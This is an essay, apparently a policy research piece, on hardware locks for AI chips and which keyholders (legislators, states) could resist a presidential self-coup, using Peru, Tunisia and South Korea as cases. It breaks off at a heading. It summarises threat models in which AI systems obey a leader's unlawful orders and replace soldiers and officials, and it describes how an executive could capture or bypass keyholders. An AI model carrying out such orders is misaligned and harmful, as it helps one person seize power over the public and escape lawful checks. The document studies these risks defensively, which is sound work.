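# Who Should Hold Keys to AI Compute If a President Stages a Self-Coup

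## Self-coups and what a key to AI compute would do

In a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, a leader who already holds office lawfully seizes power unlawfully. Typically a president closes the legislature or disables the courts, claims emergency powers and rules alone. Alberto Fujimori carried out a self-coup in Peru in April 1992, and Kais Saied did so in Tunisia in July 2021. Yoon Suk Yeol tried in South Korea in December 2024 but failed by the next day. Leaders have attempted well over a hundred self-coups since 1946, most in countries that were already autocracies.

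AI compute means the specialised chips, housed in data centers, on which companies train and run advanced AI systems. Some researchers propose building locks into these chips so that they work only while several people or institutions, called keyholders, consent. Each keyholder's cryptographic signature would count toward permitting or stopping the use of the chips. The proposals are mainly meant to guard against reckless developers, smugglers and rival states. A president who acts against the constitution is harder to guard against, because the president commands the police outside the data center and may have appointed some of the keyholders.

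### How a self-coup differs from other seizures of power

In a military coup, members of the armed forces try to overthrow the government. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, described how these coups usually unfold. Senior officers send battalions to seize important buildings, threaten anyone likely to resist, and announce over the radio that they have won. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers dread a bloodbath and want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main job is to persuade everyone in uniform that everyone else has already accepted the new order. A small part of an army can do this if the rest stays unsure.

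A president who stages a self-coup already controls much of what those officers have to capture, including the government buildings and the top of the chain of command. But the president has no legal right to act without the legislature and the courts, and so needs soldiers, police and officials to keep obeying after the lawful authority has run out.

Slow erosion of democracy, often called backsliding, can lead to the same result without an open break. The head of government fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes laws one at a time, moving some power to the executive with each change. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that observers widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. He calls the end point an "executive coup", says its date is unclear, and treats "self-coup" as a synonym. A narrower use is more helpful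 for thinking about keys, so here "self-coup" means only an open break, such as when a president locks the legislature out of its building.

Keyholders can respond to an open break because it is a distinct event. During gradual erosion, the executive has months or years to appoint friendly keyholders by lawful means, and the lock will not stop a self-coup if loyalists already hold the keys. The two often happen together. A leader may, for example, spend years weakening the courts before dissolving the legislature in an evening.

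### Why an executive would want the chips

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need other people. They need soldiers to carry the weapons, civil servants to process the orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Each group can refuse, leak or stall. That possibility restrains leaders who would otherwise go further, and the paper argues that it is one of the main reasons coups are rare in mature democracies.

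Sufficiently advanced AI could remove that restraint. In the military, robots and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers. The paper describes a scenario in which a government buys such systems in a hurry, during a confrontation with a rival power, and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Some of those systems would then carry out an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to obey the commander in chief. He also thinks a president would need only a tenth of the force to be loyal if the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

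Civilian government has the same weak point. Replacing officials with obedient software would remove their discretion and the chance that some of them blow the whistle, which is especially worrying in bodies such as electoral commissions that exist to restrain the executive. Governments also hold many legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader prosecute opponents selectively or watch far more people. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force once AI could do the strikers' work. Forethought describes another route, in which a small group gets sole access to the best AI systems. In its illustrative scenario, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, uses it for campaigning, surveillance and legal strategy, and eventually dissolves the legislature without serious opposition.

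The argument, written in April 2025, explicitly depends on AI much more capable than any deployed at the time. Such systems would beat top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Replacing soldiers and officials would also require wide deployment inside the state. There was no coup of this kind to study, so the case rests on reasoning and invented scenarios.

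If AI systems reliably refused unlawful orders themselves, a lock on the chips would add little. Davidson and his co-authors expect real pressure to build systems that way, and they do not think AI will be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. But they question whether developers can specify the right behaviour. In a constitutional crisis the president, the legislature and the courts may all claim to have the law on their side, and an AI system would have to choose among them.

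AI systems that replaced human officials would run on chips and stop working if the chips were shut off. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each working around the clock, provided that the systems were as efficient as the human brain. Whoever could stop the chips would regain something like the power of human officials to refuse orders. That power would be limited, because a drone with its own processor could keep flying after the data centers shut down, and a lock works only on chips that manufacturers built with one. A lock would most directly affect work that needs large clusters, such as mass surveillance, hacking, strategy and the training of new models.

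Forethought's proposed remedies include requiring several senior people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, perhaps with a court able to veto the orders, and requiring more sign-offs for AI research projects that use a great deal of compute. A lock would build that kind of approval into the chip.

### How the lock checks permission

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a circuit-level lock made of thousands of small "security blocks" scattered across each AI chip. Each block does a minor but essential job, such as part of an addition or the routing of data packets, and works only while it has credit left, which Petrie calls a usage allowance. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so it must be topped up before the chip can work.

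1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, known as a nonce, and sends it out to an authorizer, probably by way of the chip's owner.
2. If the authorizer agrees to further use, it signs that number with a private key that never comes near the chip. The signed reply is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry. A public key can confirm that a signature is genuine but cannot produce one.
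4. If the signature is good, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations go wrong until a new licence arrives.

Each licence fits only one random number, so an owner can't save an old licence and use it again. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches an already licensed one at roughly 10⁻²⁵, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each over five years. The chip stores only public keys, so a thief who takes it apart finds no secret. The number of blocks protects against lasers and circuit editing, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary logic alongside. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

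The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with about a billion dollars to spend. He treats a state that holds the chips and attacks them openly as the more ambitious threat, and a self-coup would pose that threat. The president's engineers would have physical access, time and perhaps the help of the chip's designers. Petrie leaves who should authorize use outside the paper's scope, though he mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as options.

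Petrie's paper presents a design and reports no finished chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty proposed mechanisms and rated each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rated control by several parties "speculative", commenting that "no prototype exists", and placed off-switches like Petrie's one step above that, as technically plausible but still in need of research and development. No lock of this kind is known to be in use on frontier AI chips.

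Some of the parts needed to lock AI chips already exist. The H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, checks that its firmware carries a valid signature when it starts, and can prove facts about its own state to a remote computer. Intel sells a product that switches processor features on by licence. Ansari still sees a substantial gap between these commercial functions and a lock that could withstand a nation-state with physical access to the chip. He also repeats an estimate that on-chip controls would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

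### Quorums, and what silence means

A single authorizer would be a poor safeguard against a president, who would need to arrest or persuade only one person. The usual answer is a k-out-of-n quorum, in which an action needs valid signatures from any k of the n keyholders. Petrie suggests a quorum mainly to protect against key theft and leaves approval by several independent parties to future work.

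A quorum can be required either to keep chips running or to stop them. Under a renewal lock, such as Petrie's design, chips stop unless a quorum keeps renewing permission. Under a revocation lock, chips run until a quorum orders them to stop.

Suppose five people hold keys and the quorum is three. On the night of a self-coup, the police detain three of them and the other two go into hiding. With a renewal lock, nobody can renew the licences unless the police force the three in custody to sign, so the chips stop when their allowance runs out. With a revocation lock, the two who are free cannot get a third signature, so the chips keep running for the president.

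More generally, an executive facing a renewal lock must obtain k signatures. An executive facing a revocation lock must only keep n − k + 1 holders from signing. With five holders the numbers look like this:

| Quorum | Renewal lock: signatures the executive must obtain | Revocation lock: holders the executive must silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

Raising the quorum makes a renewal lock harder for the president to satisfy and a revocation lock easier to defeat. Even in the middle row, where both numbers are three, the tasks differ. The president can silence keyholders by jailing them, but getting their signatures requires a threat that works or the keys themselves.

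Petrie chose renewal because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown location. In a self-coup, everybody may know where the chips are, but the executive can still unplug the cable that would carry the signal. The drawback of renewal is that an accident can also stop the chips. With a quorum of four out of five, this can happen if two key holders fall ill.

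### The shared start switch

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for several parties to share a "start switch" for large training runs. The parties would cast digital votes and vetoes on how large amounts of compute are used, and the chips would start a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically (an n-of-n quorum). The paper presents the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the same rule as part of "shared model governance", where training or running a model requires everyone involved to agree.

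Sastry and colleagues name government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible key holders. They cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a device that keeps a nuclear weapon locked until more than one authorized person has acted. They hope that sharing control would stop a lone actor from imposing huge risks on everybody else.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that shared control could "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" that has a veto. They point to well-meant rules that gave many stakeholders a veto and ended up blocking desirable projects, including progress toward the rules' own goals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the related worry that if the parties who share control shut the system down too often, it becomes useless and nobody will want a share of it. Key holders also need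 to know enough about a computing job to judge it, but the details may be commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues suggest research on cryptographic proofs that would confirm particular facts about a training run without revealing anything else.

The warning about vetoes matters more when the executive controls one of the keyholders. A regulator who answers to the president is an obvious candidate for capture. If every keyholder must approve a job, a captured regulator cannot start one alone for the president, but can block everyone else's, including those of universities, newspapers and opposition parties that depend on the same chips. Sastry and colleagues say that compute governance in general can entrench authoritarian regimes, and a lock whose keys are held by people who would abuse them would be a direct way to do it.

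Requiring approval only at the start of training also leaves a gap. A president in the middle of a self-coup may not need to train anything, because models trained months earlier, with every required signature, can do the surveillance and planning. The lock would have to cover running finished models as well as training them. Sastry and colleagues mention these "inference jobs" alongside training runs, and for a self-coup the inference jobs look more urgent.

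The proposal names no legislators, provincial governors or ordinary citizens as key holders. It addresses dangerous training runs, for which technical judgment counts heavily. Against a self-coup, it matters more whether the holder can still act.

### Four tests for a keyholder

Nobody has built the lock, so claims about the chips have to rest on designs like Petrie's. Past self-coups offer evidence about how key holders might be treated, because they show what leaders did to the people and institutions in their way. Four questions connect the designs to that history.

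1. *Is the holder free and reachable?* An absent holder cannot sign because they are detained, cut off, dissolved or dead; "dissolved" applies to a body, such as a legislature, that the executive has abolished on paper. A captured holder can sign, but the executive decides what, through force, threats, loyalty or the appointment of a replacement. Under a renewal lock absence works against the president and capture works for the president, so the two need separate answers. Reachability has a technical side as well. Petrie proposes satellite links, or storage devices carried by hand, for when the network fails. Both assume that the people guarding the data center will cooperate.

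2. *Do they still have the key?* A private key sits on some physical device in some building. Petrie recommends tamper-resistant hardware, guarded sites and encrypted backups in several places, because chips whose keys have all been destroyed would be dead for good. Every backup is also one more thing for soldiers to seize. The rules of succession matter just as much. If the key belongs to an office, it passes to whomever the executive appoints to that office; if it belongs to a named person, it may leave the country in a coat pocket.

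3. *Do the chips still accept it?* Re-keying means changing the list of keys that the chips accept, and a president who can do that has no need to arrest anyone. Petrie fixes the public keys in the circuit at manufacture, so no software update can alter them. The price is that nobody can strike out the key of a captured holder or replace that of a dead one either. If the list sits in firmware instead, whoever can sign new firmware can change the locks, and a government may be able to compel the manufacturer to do it. Even with fixed keys, the executive could order new chips with different ones, though Petrie notes that hardware usually takes years to design and make.

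4. *Can they act in time?* Self-coups move fast. Jorge Serrano's attempt in Guatemala lasted from 25 May to 5 June 1993, and Yoon's was over in a night. Holders of a revocation lock would have to find one another, agree on what had happened and collect a quorum of signatures within a window like that. Under a renewal lock the holders can sit still, and the delay depends on how much allowance the chips already have. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that an ordinary network failure does not halt legitimate work. A president would then have days of computing power left after the last willing signature, which is longer than Yoon's whole attempt.

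## Legislators as keyholders: Peru, Tunisia and South Korea

Legislators are the obvious people to hold keys against a president, because a president who stages a self-coup usually shuts down the legislature. Voters elect them, so the president cannot simply appoint friends. South Korea's National Assembly has 300 members and Tunisia's parliament had 217, so police would need many hours to detain half of either. Legislators also come from rival parties, some of which badly want the president out of office. In some countries, the constitution lets them vote to end emergency rule.

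In its plan for preventing AI-enabled coups, Forethought advises AI companies to tell legislators, "including multiple people from all major parties", what the newest systems can do, who is using them and with how much compute. If a company withholds a powerful strategic system from the public, Forethought would give trusted outsiders, including legislators, the same access as the head of state. It accepts that a determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy chance, and a coalition of other powerful people might be strong enough to keep a safeguard in place. These measures would give legislators knowledge and tools, but no way to stop a chip from running.

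Jordan Fisher's essay *Rapid fire governance* comes closer to giving legislators a key. It is a loose collection of ideas for adapting American democracy to AI, some of which Fisher says are bad. Fisher expects the executive to automate first, leaving a human Congress unable to follow what the government is doing. He therefore proposes that every member have AI as strong as the executive's best, that Congress as a whole have as much compute as the executive, and that its AI systems be able to read everything the executive's systems produce. If they find unconstitutional conduct, Congress should be able to suspend payments for the executive's AI compute. Fisher wants this power to work fast because a month's delay could do as much damage as years of subversion at human speed.

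Cutting off payment is a weaker check than holding a key. It does nothing about chips that the government already owns. Where the government rents its chips, officials have to stop the money and the supplier has to stop the service, and during a self-coup the president can pressure both. A lock that accepted legislators' signatures would not depend on either of them, but the legislators would still need to be free, to reach one another and to agree. Three self-coups show how well legislators met those conditions when they had votes but no keys.

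### Peru, April 1992

On the evening of Sunday 5 April 1992, Alberto Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, reorganising the courts and suspending the articles of the constitution that conflicted with his government's aims. He had won the presidency two years earlier as an outsider, and his party held few seats. He argued that Peru could not wait the three years that a lawful reform of the legislature would take, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru's President Suspends Constitution and Congress*.

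Troops moved at the same time. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *The Situation Since April 5, 1992* summarises complaints that the new government took over and closed the Legislative Palace and the Palace of Justice, put the heads of both houses and other members under house arrest, searched private homes, and held political leaders for several days without revealing where they were. Andina's *Peru*, a retrospective by the state news agency, dates the arrest of Roberto Ramírez del Villar, president of the Chamber of Deputies, to 5 April. Congress therefore lost its building and one of its two presiding officers on the day its dissolution was announced.

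The armed forces backed the president in an "Official Communiqué No. 001," and the Joint Chiefs of Staff declared the "most decided support" of the military and police. On Monday the newspapers could print the announcement and the communiqué in full, but no criticism. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the daily *La República* came out with three blank pages where censors had removed material. Human Rights Watch counted 21 journalists whom the new regime held incommunicado for several days. A member of Congress at home that morning would have had trouble finding out which colleagues were free, let alone what they intended to do.

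Most lawmakers condemned the closure but had little power to resist it. Police beat one prominent senator when he tried to attend a protest meeting in Lima. Soldiers and tanks guarded the closed Congress, and neither the army nor the police would have recognised its votes. Most Peruvians approved of the self-coup, and Fujimori held elections for a new Congress in November 1992 only because of foreign pressure. His supporters won a majority, and the new Congress wrote a new constitution. In November 2007, Peru's Supreme Court sentenced ten former officials for their part in the self-coup, too late to help the lawmakers Fujimori had removed.

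### Tunisia, July 2021 to March 2022

Tunisian president Kais Saied's self-coup took longer. He announced on the night of 25 July 2021 that he was suspending parliament, dismissing the prime minister and lifting members' immunity from prosecution. He relied on an emergency article of the constitution, although the same article required parliament to remain in continuous session during the emergency. A constitutional court could have ruled on the contradiction, but nobody had yet appointed its judges. Within hours soldiers had barricaded the parliament building, and they turned away the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, who sat down outside in protest. Many Tunisians were fed up with the government and the state of the hospitals, and tens of thousands came out to celebrate.

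Saied left most members at liberty but made it hard for them to work as a parliament. In August he extended his measures "until further notice", and in September he announced that he would rule by decree. The parliament building was closed, but members could have met over Microsoft Teams, as they had during the coronavirus pandemic. On the evening of 1 October they found that somebody had shut their Teams accounts and taken down parliament's website, according to The New Arab's *Parliament website and remote meeting accounts of MPs blocked in Tunisia* (2021). Rafik Amara, a member from the Heart of Tunisia party, suggested that the assembly's own administration had done this on the president's orders. Security forces also stopped members who tried to enter the building that day. By then members had lost their salaries and their immunity.

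Tunisia's parliament finally met on 30 March 2022, 248 days after its suspension. The session was due to begin on Zoom at 2 p.m., but shortly before then Zoom and Teams stopped working across the country. Reuters journalists, whose report ran in Business Recorder, noticed the failure at about 1:30 p.m. and could not tell whether it was political. Freedom House, the American democracy monitor, later recorded it as a block. The members switched to GoToMeeting. Middle East Eye's *Tunisia* put attendance at 123, and DW's *Tunisian president announces dissolution of parliament* (2022) put it at 124. Of these, 116 voted for a law cancelling Saied's measures, seven more than the 109 needed to pass it. "Legally, Saied cannot do anything", a Tunisian political analyst told Middle East Eye.

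Saied dissolved parliament by decree the same day. He called the meeting an attempted coup and announced that the members would face prosecution. Amnesty International's *Tunisia* (2022) reported in April that the authorities had opened criminal investigations against at least 20 of them and that police had questioned at least nine, including the speaker. The members' lawyers said the investigations relied on a penal code article that carries the death penalty for trying to change the form of government. A court had sentenced one member, Yassine Ayari, to ten months in prison that February for calling the president's takeover a coup.

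The vote did not change how Tunisia was run. On the day, Reuters, in a report carried by Rappler, doubted that it would loosen Saied's grip, and four months later he won a referendum on a new constitution that enlarged his powers. The members had overcome real obstacles to meet and had voted by a clear majority. But the army, the police and the ministries kept taking orders from the president, and nothing they used depended on parliament's consent.

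### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's legislators had a more useful power. Under Article 77(5) of the constitution, the president must repeal martial law if a majority of all members, or 151 of 300, demands it.

Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The opposition, which held a majority in the National Assembly, had impeached members of his cabinet and cut his budget, and he accused it of siding with North Korea. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, immediately ordered all members to the main hall. Riot police were already holding back a crowd outside, busloads more were on the way, and helicopters were bringing in troops. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the building, begged citizens to come and help the members inside, and climbed a fence to get into the grounds, as did Woo, who was 67. Rising and Kim (2024),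 in *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*, report that more than 150 members had arrived by around midnight, though many who got there after the police and soldiers struggled to reach the chamber.

Soldiers broke windows to get in. Members' aides and staff piled up barricades and fought them at the doors, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly votes unanimously to repeal martial law*. At around 1 a.m. the 190 members in the hall, from both the ruling party and the opposition, voted unanimously to end martial law. Woo told the troops to leave, and within minutes they began to. Yoon went back on television to say he was withdrawing them, and martial law ended at about 4:30 a.m., after a cabinet meeting. It had lasted about six hours.

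Yoon later said that he had never meant to prevent the vote, but Human Rights Watch (2024) recounts that the colonel who led the special forces into the building said his superiors had ordered him to stop more than 150 members from gathering. The head of the national police testified that the military had asked for help in finding and detaining 15 people, including the leaders of the biggest parties. Troops also went to the election commission and took the phones of five officials. The order to the colonel shows that the planners had worked out how many members the Assembly needed. If they had kept 40 of the 190 out of the hall, the motion would have fallen short.

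The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December by 204 votes to 85, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, because he had sent troops to stop the National Assembly from functioning. The judges did not hold that declaring martial law unlawfully was in itself insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that they thought this would discourage presidents from using the army in a genuine emergency. The court also jailed people who had helped Yoon, including the head of the Assembly's own security guard, who received three years, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

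Both sides appealed against Yoon's sentence. The special prosecutor has again asked for the death penalty, although South Korea has executed nobody since 1997, according to Arab News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon*. Yoon maintains that he declared martial law only as a warning to the opposition. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). In a separate case, the Supreme Court in July 2026 upheld a seven-year sentence against him for, among other things, bypassing his cabinet and using his bodyguards to resist arrest. ICTJ's *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026) describes this as the first of the martial law cases to reach the country's highest court.

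On 4 December 2026 the High Court cut Yoon's sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), the drones were meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. If a lock needs legislators' permission to keep chips running, a president who can stage a military emergency may get some of their signatures without threatening anybody, because members who believe a war is starting will want the army's computers to work.

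### What a key would have changed

| | Peru, 1992 | Tunisia, 2021–22 | South Korea, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the building | Troops closed it at once | Troops closed it within hours; members met online eight months later | Police and troops tried to seal it; 190 members got in |
| Legal force of a vote | The president had dissolved Congress and suspended parts of the constitution | Members passed a law; the president ignored it and dissolved parliament | The constitution obliged the president to comply |
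| Conduct of troops | Publicly backed the president | Kept members out of the building | Broke in, then left after the vote |
| Public support for the leader | Majority in favour | Wide at first, weaker later | Crowds protested at once |
| Outcome | Self-coup succeeded | Self-coup succeeded | Self-coup failed in about six hours |

South Korea differs from the other two countries in nearly every row, so the table cannot show which difference explains why the self-coup failed there. Its legislators had a clear legal power, a crowd at the gates, and soldiers who were reluctant to hurt anyone. Such failures are also unusual. *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed* (Jancuk, 2026) cites the political scientist John J. Chin's finding that four out of five attempted self-coups succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts.

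Still, the numbers of members allow a rough estimate of what a key would have added. Suppose each government had depended on locked AI compute for surveillance and planning, and the quorum was a bare majority of the legislature.

A key would have made the most difference in Tunisia. Under a revocation lock, the 116 members who voted on 30 March could have stopped the chips by signing an order. Saied's decree dissolving parliament would not have cryptographically invalidated their signatures. To restart the chips, he would have needed new signatures from a majority or a way around the lock. The members' order would also have worked without any soldier or official taking their side.

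But the order would have come 248 days late. By then Saied had ruled by decree for months and could already have got most of what he wanted from the chips. The majority was also thin. The order required 109 signatures, so he could have blocked it by keeping eight of the 116 members from signing. Police put at least 20 members under investigation in the days after the vote, so they could easily have targeted eight beforehand.

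A renewal lock would have worked earlier and without any meeting. Saied would have needed 109 members to sign for him soon after 25 July, when the chips' first allowance ran out. Even if every member who did not vote against him in March had signed, he would have had 101, eight short. That is some protection, but a thin margin against a president who controls the police. The margin could also have been smaller in July, when crowds were celebrating and more members might have signed willingly.

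The same calculation gives a safer result in South Korea. Since 190 members voted to lift martial law, Yoon would have needed all 110 others and 41 of the 190 to renew the licences. The 85 votes against his impeachment are probably a better measure of his support. But a renewal lock would have had no effect that night if its licences lasted for days. Only a revocation lock could have acted within the six hours, and the members already had the votes to use one. Because the soldiers left anyway, the key would have been needed only if Yoon had refused to give in. It could have mattered more if the soldiers had reached the hall first, since members stuck at the fence could have signed from outside.

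In Peru a revocation lock would probably have failed. The presiding officers were under guard, other members were in custody, and with censors in the newsrooms the rest would have struggled to organise a majority. A renewal lock would have been a better fit, because Fujimori closed Congress when he could not get majorities there. But the executive would have known exactly where to find members under house arrest when it wanted their signatures. It is unclear how long they would have held out with the army and most of the public behind the president.

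All three estimates assume that the leader would have treated legislators with keys as he treated legislators without them, so they overstate how many would still be able to sign. Saied could leave most members free for eight months because they could do little to harm him. If 109 signatures could have switched off his computers, he would have had reason to arrest those members on the first night. Yoon's list of 15 names might have been much longer if legislators had held keys.

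Legislators also look so reliable in these cases because all three presidents faced a legislature that was obstructing them, which is largely why they attacked it. A president with a loyal majority has no need to close parliament and could count on its members to renew every licence.

A different problem is that a hostile majority might misuse its keys. Yoon's excuse for martial law was that the opposition had made the country ungovernable by impeaching officials and cutting budgets. The trial court rejected that justification but accepted that the constitution had no good way to resolve such a deadlock. If the same majority were able to switch off the government's computers, it could threaten to do so in every budget fight. Sastry and colleagues warn that parties may abuse a veto, and this concern is especially strong for legislators because bargaining is their job. A president might also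 find it easier to win over the public and the army by claiming that parliament was about to switch off the country's defences.

One remedy is to require signatures from more than one party. The vote in Seoul would have met that requirement, since members of Yoon's own party joined it. But a president would then only have to keep a single party in line. If the rule had required, say, 151 signatures with at least ten from the president's party, a disciplined ruling party could have protected Yoon completely. A higher overall threshold has the same defect in a milder form. At two-thirds, or 200 of 300, the 190 members in the hall would have been too few to act.

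### One key for the legislature, or one for each member

The simplest arrangement gives the legislature a single key. The speaker or the clerk would keep it on a secure device and use it after a valid vote. Chips would need to recognise only one public key, which would stay the same after elections. The legislature would follow its ordinary procedures, so nobody could claim that a few members had acted without the others' knowledge.

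If the legislature held a single key, soldiers would look for it first in a self-coup. The military controlled the parliament buildings in Peru and Tunisia within hours, and in Peru the presiding officers were under arrest. Keeping the device elsewhere helps only if its guards stay loyal to the members. In Seoul the head of the Assembly's own guard went to prison for his part in the insurrection, and in Tunis a member suspected parliament's administrators of shutting members out. In Peru the legislature's key would also have passed to the new Congress, which had a pro-Fujimori majority.

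If each member held a key, the police would have to find the members one by one, and closing the parliament building would matter little. But members are easy to threaten, since each has a family, a home address and a phone. The Korean troops took phones from election officials, which suggests that a key stored on an ordinary phone would be lost on the first night. A separate small device with a PIN, and a spare in another city, would be safer, though each spare is another device the police could find.

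If the chips hold a list of several hundred legislators' public keys, someone also has to update the list whenever an election changes the membership. Petrie's unalterable keys would leave defeated members on the list for the life of the chip, while an editable list would let a president quickly replace opposition members' keys with those of loyalists.

A threshold signature would avoid part of this problem. The members would share one secret key that nobody ever holds whole. Any quorum could combine their shares to produce a single signature, which the chip would check against one public key. After an election, the old members could issue new shares of the same key to the new members, and the chip's circuit would not need to change. The old shares would remain dangerous until their owners destroyed them, because a large enough group of former members could still sign together. Their ability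 to do so might be an advantage against a president who had dissolved parliament.

Passing the key shares to new members would require a quorum of the outgoing members. If a president closes the legislature and then holds a controlled election, the dissolved members can refuse to hand over their shares, which keeps the keys from loyalists for as long as the refusal lasts. But after a genuine transition, someone has to persuade the old members to cooperate, including those who resent having just lost their seats.

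### Signing in the chamber or from a distance

Requiring members to sign in the chamber lets colleagues and cameras see who is there and that nobody is being forced at gunpoint. Members hear a debate before they act, and a foreign intelligence service cannot steal the vote by hacking their phones. The scenes in Seoul also made it hard for the soldiers outside to mistake what was happening. But a president can prevent members from signing just by blocking the door, which took a few hours in Peru and Tunisia.

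With remote signing, the Korean members would not have had to climb the fence. But remote access can be cut off, as it was in Tunisia. The members' Teams accounts belonged to parliament's system, and somebody shut them all at once. The commercial services they tried next also failed, and they needed a third platform to finish the session. Each member should therefore keep their own remote key, and the chips should accept it without contacting any server that the government or parliament runs.

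A signature is also far easier to send than a video call. One common type is 64 bytes, short enough to fit in a text message or on a slip of paper. Members would still need to agree on when to sign, but they could do that by phone or in small groups, and a messenger could collect the signatures. Getting them into a data center that the executive has cut off would be harder.

Coercion is hard to detect when members sign remotely, because they can produce the same valid signature in a cell as at home. This matters little for an order to stop the chips, which the president has no reason to force members to sign, but a great deal for an order to restart them or renew permission. A sensible compromise would let members stop the chips from anywhere but require them to meet in person to restart them, in a public session with foreign or independent observers if necessary. A hacked or mistaken stop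 would still be possible, and the outage would last until members could meet.

Signatures are also useful in a self-coup because people, not only chips, can check them. Members who had signed an order to stop could publish it abroad, and any officer or official with a laptop could confirm that a majority of the legislature had signed it, whatever was being broadcast on television. This would have been useful in Lima in 1992, when newspapers were allowed to print only one side, even if the signatures had controlled no chips.

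### The American objection

An American court would probably strike down a law that let a majority of Congress stop the executive's chips by signing an order. Under the Constitution, a bill becomes law only after both houses pass it and the president signs it, or after two-thirds of each house override a veto. Each use of the key would change what the executive could lawfully do without the president's signature or a two-thirds vote, which lawyers call a legislative veto. Keys for individual members look even weaker, because 218 representatives signing at home are not a sitting of the House. South Korea avoids this problem because its constitution gives the Assembly the power to end martial law.

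The constitutional objection matters even though a president in the middle of a self-coup will not wait for a court's opinion. If a court has already ruled the lock unconstitutional, the president can have it removed openly and legally in peacetime. If the question is still unsettled when the self-coup begins, a chipmaker's lawyers or a general who wants an excuse to obey can cite the doubt as a reason to comply with the president.

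Fisher's answer is the power of the purse, Congress's authority over what the government may spend. That works well for money Congress has not yet granted. To cut off already granted money midyear, Congress would ordinarily need a new law, which the president could veto. The fast suspension Fisher asks for faces the same objection as the key.

Permission that expires is on firmer legal ground, because it can lapse without a veto. Congress could authorise the government's use of large AI clusters for a fixed period and require the lock to stop accepting licences when the period ends, unless Congress renews the authority. This is a renewal lock written into law, and the president would have every reason to sign each extension. The difficulty is setting the length of the period. An annual authorisation could leave a president with eleven months of compute after closing Congress, while a weekly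 one would put the government's computers at risk in every parliamentary dispute. Somebody would also have to issue the licences and judge whether the authorisation was still in force, and that person would become the keyholder the president needed to capture.

A contract could achieve part of the same result. Forethought points out that governments cannot unilaterally change the terms of service for AI systems they buy. A company that owns the chips could therefore sell its service on the condition that it stops when a majority of Congress signs an order. The order would only trigger the company's own contractual right. A court might reject that distinction, and a president could refuse to buy on such terms or use emergency powers to take over the data center. The surest route is a constitutional amendment like South Korea's Article 77(5). An amendment would not need the president's signature,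 but it would need the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states.

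## State, regional and local governments as keyholders

Legislators have to assemble before they can act, but a state governor can act alone and has a staff and a police force that does not report to the president. In a federation such as the United States or Germany, the constitution divides power between the national government and the states. Defenders of federalism have long argued that this gives citizens double protection, because each level of government can resist abuses by the other. A president planning a self-coup has to deal with many state governments, not just the national legislature.

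Governors also win office in their own elections, so some of them will usually belong to the opposition. Every data center needs permits from the state it is in, usually buys power from a utility that the state regulates, and has state police nearby. If the executive cut a data center's network connection, a governor could send an officer to the gate with a signed stop order on a storage device, which most legislators could not do.

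Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI oversight laws that rely on the executive for enforcement stop working when an unfriendly administration takes office. It cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded in the first week of the new term. As one remedy, it proposes that Congress fund technical experts to help state attorneys general, whom a president cannot dismiss. The experts would help states investigate AI products but would not give any state a way to stop a chip from running.

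### The Texas power grid

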